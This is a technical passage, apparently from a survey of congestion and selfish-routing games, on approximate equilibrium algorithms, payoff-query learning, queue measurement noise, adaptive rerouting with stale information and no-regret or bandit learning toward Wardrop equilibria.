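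Players in the same phase have broadly similar costs, so each move lowers the potential by a significant fraction and the phase ends after polynomially many moves. It is harder to show that later phases don't disturb players whose paths are already fixed. Suppose the players who move in phase i account for a significant amount of potential. Each player in block i saves more than their new cost on their last move, so together these savings would cut the moving players' potential by more than half. But block i was already close to equilibrium after the previous phase, and with linear latencies the potential at such a point is at most about twice its minimum. The potential therefore cannot fall that far, so the players who move must have too little effect to matter to those in earlier blocks.

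The algorithm needs at most about n^6 moves for linear latencies. For polynomials of degree d, the approximation factor is d^O(d). Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi (2020), in *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games*, obtain better factors by making players respond to modified latencies during the algorithm, which brings them closer to the minimum potential. The factors, to which one must add an arbitrarily small ε, are:

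| Degree of the latency polynomials | Earlier factor | Factor of Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 20 | 8.60 |
| 4 | 111 | 27.46 |
| 5 | 571 | 98.14 |

These worst-case guarantees are weak for steep latencies. For polynomials of degree 4, which traffic engineers often use, a player might still be able to cut their travel time by a factor of 27.

The coefficients must be non-negative to limit how much the latency can jump when another user arrives. A linear latency with non-negative coefficients at most doubles when a second user arrives, whereas 10k − 9 rises from 1 to 11. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with negative constants such as −9, finding a ρ-approximate equilibrium is again PLS-complete for any ρ computable in polynomial time. They left open whether a factor of 1 + ε is possible for linear latencies with non-negative coefficients,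 but thought it was not.

Hard instances may depend on an unlikely combination of exact numbers. *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2023) examines this by adding random noise to the latencies. The expected time to find a (1 + ε)-approximate equilibrium is then polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, as long as the noise is not too concentrated. A comparable result for exact equilibria covers only a restricted class of games.

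## Computing the routing when latencies are unknown

The algorithms described so far take the latency functions as input. If these functions are unknown, an operator who controls the routing can choose which loads to test. Without such an operator, users have to find the equilibrium by trial and error.

### Testing chosen splits

An operator who knows the form of the latency functions needs few tests. The latency of a simple queue, d_i + 1/(μ_i − x), has two unknowns, d_i and μ_i, so exact average latencies at two different loads determine it. Two tests are therefore enough for all the servers, provided every server's load differs between them. The threshold algorithm can then compute the routing.

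In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013) bound the number of tests an operator needs to find an equilibrium without a formula for the latencies. Their model has n users with equal, indivisible jobs and m servers whose latencies never fall as load grows. Each test, or query, assigns users to servers and returns the exact latency of every server in use. O(log n · log² m/log log m + m) queries are enough to find a pure equilibrium. With a million users and 100 servers, there are 100 million latencies to learn, but the bound is only about 420 queries, ignoring constant factors.

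Any algorithm needs at least about log n + m queries. The m term is needed because, even with a single user, the algorithm must query all m servers to find the fastest. For the log n term, suppose there are two servers, one that always has latency 1 and another that has latency 0 up to some unknown load and 2 beyond it. The equilibrium depends on exactly where the jump is, and in the worst case each query only halves the range of possible positions.

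The algorithm builds on the chunk-halving method of Gairing, Lücking and colleagues for equal jobs. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Observe the latency of each server with all n users on it, and put everyone on the fastest as a single block.
2. Halve the block size. Each server now attracts at most one extra block, because two of them would equal one old block, which had no reason to move there. At most m − 1 blocks therefore move.
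3. Observe the latency that each server would have with one extra block, and guess the number q of blocks that will move. The next block to move would then face the (q + 1)-th lowest of these latencies.
4. For each server, use bisection to find how many blocks would leave for a server with that latency. If the total exceeds q, the guess was too low, and if it falls short, the guess was too high. Repeat with a new guess until the two agree.
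5. Move the blocks and return to step 2, until each block is a single user.

One query can test a load on every server, so the bisections in step 4 run at the same time, and each halving takes about log² m queries. Fearnley and colleagues reduce the number of queries by a further factor of log log m by dividing blocks into about log m pieces instead of two.

Step 1 is a problem for queues, because a small server can't carry all the traffic. The operator would need to know roughly what each server's capacity is and treat the delay at any higher load as infinite. The bounds also assume exact answers, but a measured average delay varies by chance.

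### Noise near capacity

Delays at a busy server vary widely, and successive delays are similar because a backlog affects everyone who arrives before it clears. More observations therefore add less information than one might expect. Suppose an operator averages the number of jobs at a simple queue over time and divides by the load, which gives the average latency. By a standard formula of queueing theory, a relative standard error of r requires about

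2(1 + ρ)/(ρ(1 − ρ)² r²)

average service times, where ρ = x/μ is the share of capacity in use. For a capacity of 10 jobs per second and a standard error of 10 percent, this gives:

| Load (jobs per second) | Average latency (seconds) | Observation time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 1 | 70 minutes |
| 9.9 | 10 | 4.7 days |

Few servers have constant traffic for five days, so an operator can hardly measure the latency of a nearly full one. This affects the routing less than it might seem, because near capacity a small change in load changes the latency a lot. At a load of 9.9 jobs per second, a 10 percent error in the latency corresponds to an error of only about 0.01 jobs per second in the load.

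### Users who switch servers

If nobody controls the routing, users may look around from time to time and switch. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, study many tiny users who read latencies from a bulletin board. The board shows new figures only at fixed intervals, so users often act on old information. At random times, each user does the following:

1. Pick another server at random.
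2. Compare its posted latency with that of the current server.
3. If the other server is faster, switch with a probability that increases with the gain.

Fischer and Vöcking show that traffic oscillates if users always switch to the faster server, however often the posted latencies are updated. Take two queues with a capacity of 10 jobs per second each, no travel delay and 8 jobs per second in total. The loads start at 5 and 3, so the posted latencies are 200 and 143 ms. Suppose that between updates, half the users on each server check the other one and switch if its posted latency is lower. Half of server 1's users then leave, and the loads become 2.5 and 5.5. After the next update, half of server 2's users leave because it is now slower, and the loads become 5.25 and 2.75. The loads approach a cycle in which the servers swap 5.33 and 2.67 every round. The average latency in this cycle is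 188 ms, compared with 167 ms for an even split. More frequent updates would only make the swings smaller.

Now let users switch with a probability of five times the gain in seconds. The initial gain of 57 ms gives a probability of 0.29, so the loads become 4.29 and 3.71, then 4.12 and 3.88, then 4.05 and 3.95. Each round removes more than half the imbalance.

The same rule fails near capacity. If 18 jobs arrive per second and the loads are 9.1 and 8.9, the latencies are 1.11 and 0.91 seconds. Five times the gain is slightly more than 1, so every user who checks will switch, which would push server 2 to a load of 13.45. Here the multiplier must be below about 0.22 for small imbalances to shrink, whereas at 8 jobs per second anything below 18 is small enough. Latency rises much more steeply near capacity, so each switch changes the gap more.

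Fischer (2007), in *Dynamic Selfish Routing*, proves more generally that users reach a Wardrop equilibrium despite old information if they reduce their switching rate in inverse proportion to the maximum slope of the latency functions and to the time between updates. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Wardrop Equilibrium in Discrete-Time Selfish Routing with Time-Varying Bounded Delays*, prove that a rerouting algorithm converges even when information delays are unknown and changing, as long as they are bounded.

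Selfish users can deviate from a stabilising rule whenever this benefits them, as Scherrer, Legner and colleagues point out in *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures*. In the example with 8 jobs per second, server 2 is still faster after the first round, so a user who switches at once does better than one who follows the rule.

### How long switching takes

The maximum slope is a pessimistic measure of how fast users can safely move. Fischer shows that elasticity, the percentage by which latency rises when load rises by one percent, matters more. For polynomials with non-negative coefficients, elasticity is at most the degree. *Fast Convergence to Wardrop Equilibria by Adaptive Sampling Methods* (Fischer, Räcke and Vöcking, 2010) describes a method that combines exploring servers at random with copying other users' choices, which favours servers that already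 carry much traffic. With this method, users reach an approximate equilibrium in a time that depends only logarithmically on the maximum slope.

A simple queue with load x, capacity μ and no travel delay has elasticity x/(μ − x). With a capacity of 10, the elasticity is 0.67 at a load of 4, 9 at a load of 9 and 99 at a load of 9.9. It grows without limit as the load approaches capacity, so bounds based on elasticity also become weaker there.

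In *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing*, Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues analyse n users with indivisible jobs on m identical servers, where latency equals the number of users. In each round, every user picks a server at random and compares its number of users, X_j, with the number on the current server, X_i. If X_j is smaller, the user switches with probability 1 − X_j/X_i. For example, if there are two servers with 600 and 200 users, on average half of the 600 check the other server and two thirds of those switch, so 200 users move and each server ends up with 400.

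For any number of servers, this rule makes all expected loads equal after one round, so no user can expect to gain by deviating from it. The remaining imbalance is due to chance and is roughly the square root of the imbalance before the round. When there are far more users than servers, the loads are therefore nearly equal after O(log log n) rounds. Perfect balance takes an expected O(log log n + m⁴) rounds if users never move to a server with just one user fewer, which would gain them nothing. If they do, the expected time can be exponential in the number of servers.

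### An early test by simulation

Mancuso and colleagues tested their model on real servers by imposing an equilibrium they had computed beforehand. Xie, Qiu and colleagues, in *On Self Adaptive Routing in Dynamic Environments*, had already used simulations in 2004 to test whether routers could find one without knowing the latency functions. For each destination, a router forwards packets to its neighbours at random, according to a set of probabilities. When a neighbour reports its estimated delay to the destination, the router takes three steps:

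1. Mix the new delay into its running estimate for that neighbour. The delay learning factor is the weight on the new figure.
2. Raise the probabilities of neighbours that are faster than average and lower the others, in proportion to the difference. The routing learning factor sets the size of the change, and a small random disturbance prevents the router from getting stuck.
3. Rescale the result to valid probabilities, and reserve a small share of packets for trying all neighbours equally.

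This leads to the equilibrium. To reach the optimum, routers report marginal latencies instead.

Xie and colleagues ran the method in ns-2, a packet-level network simulator, on maps of the AT&T, Sprint and Tiscali networks with 19 to 32 nodes. Once the routing had settled, they tripled the traffic for two seconds, permanently, or gradually over seven seconds. In another test, they cut 5 percent of the links.

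The routing settled quickly in every case, and average latency then fluctuated by about 10 percent. Latency was about 25 percent higher after the link failures than before. Selfish routing had nearly the same average latency as optimal routing, and in most cases it was 20 to 30 percent faster than always taking the path with the fewest links. However, selfish routing seriously overloaded some links. Shifting traffic away from links above a set utilisation fixed this with little increase in latency.

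Larger learning factors sped up convergence but also increased fluctuations. Xie and colleagues recommend 0.4 to 0.6 for delays and 0.2 to 0.4 for routing. Their convergence proof requires both factors to shrink towards zero, but their simulations used constant factors, which lets the routing adapt to new traffic but leaves some permanent fluctuation. All the simulated routers followed the same protocol, so the results don't show what independent selfish users would do.

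### Learning without regret

*Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010) assumes much less about how tiny users behave. A user's regret is their average latency so far minus the average latency of the single server that would have been best in hindsight. Users may follow any method whose regret tends to zero. One such method is exponential weights, in which the user keeps a weight for each server and picks servers with probabilities proportional to these weights. After each day, the user multiplies each weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is that server's latency that day and η is a step size.

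If latencies lie between 0 and 1, the regret on m parallel servers is at most ε after O((log m)/ε²) days. For linear latencies, Blum and colleagues prove that the average routing over these days is an approximate equilibrium, meaning its average latency is within ε of the fastest server's. For nonlinear latencies with slope at most s, the number of days grows as s²/ε⁴.

The average routing can be in equilibrium even when no single day's routing is. In an example by Blum and colleagues, each of two servers has latency 0 up to a load limit and latency 1 above it. The limit is 1/3 for server 1 and 2/3 for server 2, so one unit of traffic split exactly at these limits would have zero latency. Suppose instead that server 1 is slightly over its limit on odd days and server 2 on even days. Each server then has latency 1 on half the days, so neither would have been a better permanent choice, and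 users have almost no regret. The average loads are 1/3 and 2/3, which is the equilibrium, but users experience an average latency of about 1/2.

The example relies on latencies that jump. When their slopes are bounded, Blum and colleagues prove that the daily routing is also within ε of equilibrium on all but a fraction ε of days. But the bound on the number of days grows as 1/ε⁸, a factor of 100 million for ε = 0.1. A guarantee for every day is impossible, because users with low regret may still make occasional bad choices, perhaps all on the same day.

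Exponential weights can also oscillate if the step size η is too large. For two links with latency x^p, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that the even split is stable if ηN^p is below 2^(p+1)/p, where N is the size of the population. With p = 4, doubling the population therefore lowers the limit on η by a factor of 16. For the two queues above, the limits on η are 18 at 8 jobs per second and 0.22 at 18 jobs per second, the same as for the switching rule.

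Random fluctuations in latency, or noise, also slow learning. According to *Fast Routing under Uncertainty* (Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021), the error of the exponential weights algorithm shrinks as 1/√T after T rounds, with or without noise. Accelerated methods reach 1/T² without noise but can fail with it. Making the error 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds at the first rate and ten times as many at the second. Vu and colleagues give a method that achieves 1/T² without noise and 1/√T with it, without knowing in advance which case applies.

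If users keep reacting equally strongly to each new disturbance, the current routing may never settle. In *Balancing Traffic in Networks*, Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009) model persistent fluctuations and find that only strict equilibria, where each group of users has a single best path, remain stable. An equilibrium that splits a group between equally fast servers is not strict.

### When users see only their own delay

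Users often learn the delay only on the server they chose, which is known as bandit feedback. They can still estimate every server's delay by dividing the observed delay by the probability of choosing that server and recording zero for the others. If a user picks a server one time in ten and its delay is 200 ms, the user records 2,000 ms each time they pick it and zero otherwise, which averages to 200 ms. The estimate is noisier for servers that are chosen rarely, so users must keep trying every server.

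Users lose time when they try slow servers, and a user who will make few further trips has little reason to explore. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) studies travellers who learn about random delays that depend on traffic. Steady-state traffic approaches the Wardrop equilibrium as travellers become more patient and make more trips. If mean delays are affine, the fixed tolls described earlier lead to the social optimum in the same limit.

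*Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) gives the latest method for routing. It covers players with indivisible jobs and the same options, who see both the delay and the number of users on the servers they choose. In round t, the most that any player could expect to gain by deviating from the current routing is O(t^(−1/3)). In 2023, Panageas and colleagues proved a bound of O(T^(−1/5)), but only on the average gain over T rounds. Reducing the bound tenfold takes 1,000 times as many rounds with the new method and 100,000 times as many with the old one.

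The target is the equilibrium in which all players use the same probabilities. Rosenthal's potential, averaged over the players' random choices, is convex when those probabilities are the same, but players may be able to lower it by using different ones. Michou and colleagues therefore add a penalty for differing from the average player. The penalty is zero at the target and, if large enough, makes the whole function convex. Players can't see one another's probabilities, but they can estimate the average from the number of users they meet.

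This agreement can leave players worse off. When two players with unit jobs share two identical servers, each learns to choose a server at random with equal probability, although both would be better off if they used different servers. The method also works only if everyone follows it. If one player always uses server 1, the other should always use server 2, but the penalty makes the second player keep using server 1 for a fixed share of the time.

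Part of the remaining error comes from exploration. Players spend about a t^(−1/3) share of their choices trying servers, so even if one server is always slower, they keep losing time on it at that rate. In two-player zero-sum games with bandit feedback, t^(−1/3) is the best possible expected rate for current play, compared with t^(−1/2) for average play. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) achieves t^(−1/2) for current play too, if players can also see what their opponent did. Routing games are not zero-sum, so these limits don't automatically apply to them.

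The learning guarantees of Blum and colleagues and of Michou and colleagues also assume a maximum latency, which queues don't have. An operator can create one by turning jobs away before a server gets too full, but the choice of limit affects how fast users learn. In the proof by Michou and colleagues, the bound on the noise grows with the square of the maximum latency. Halving the spare capacity left at the limit doubles the maximum latency of a simple queue without travel delay, which quadruples that part of the bound.
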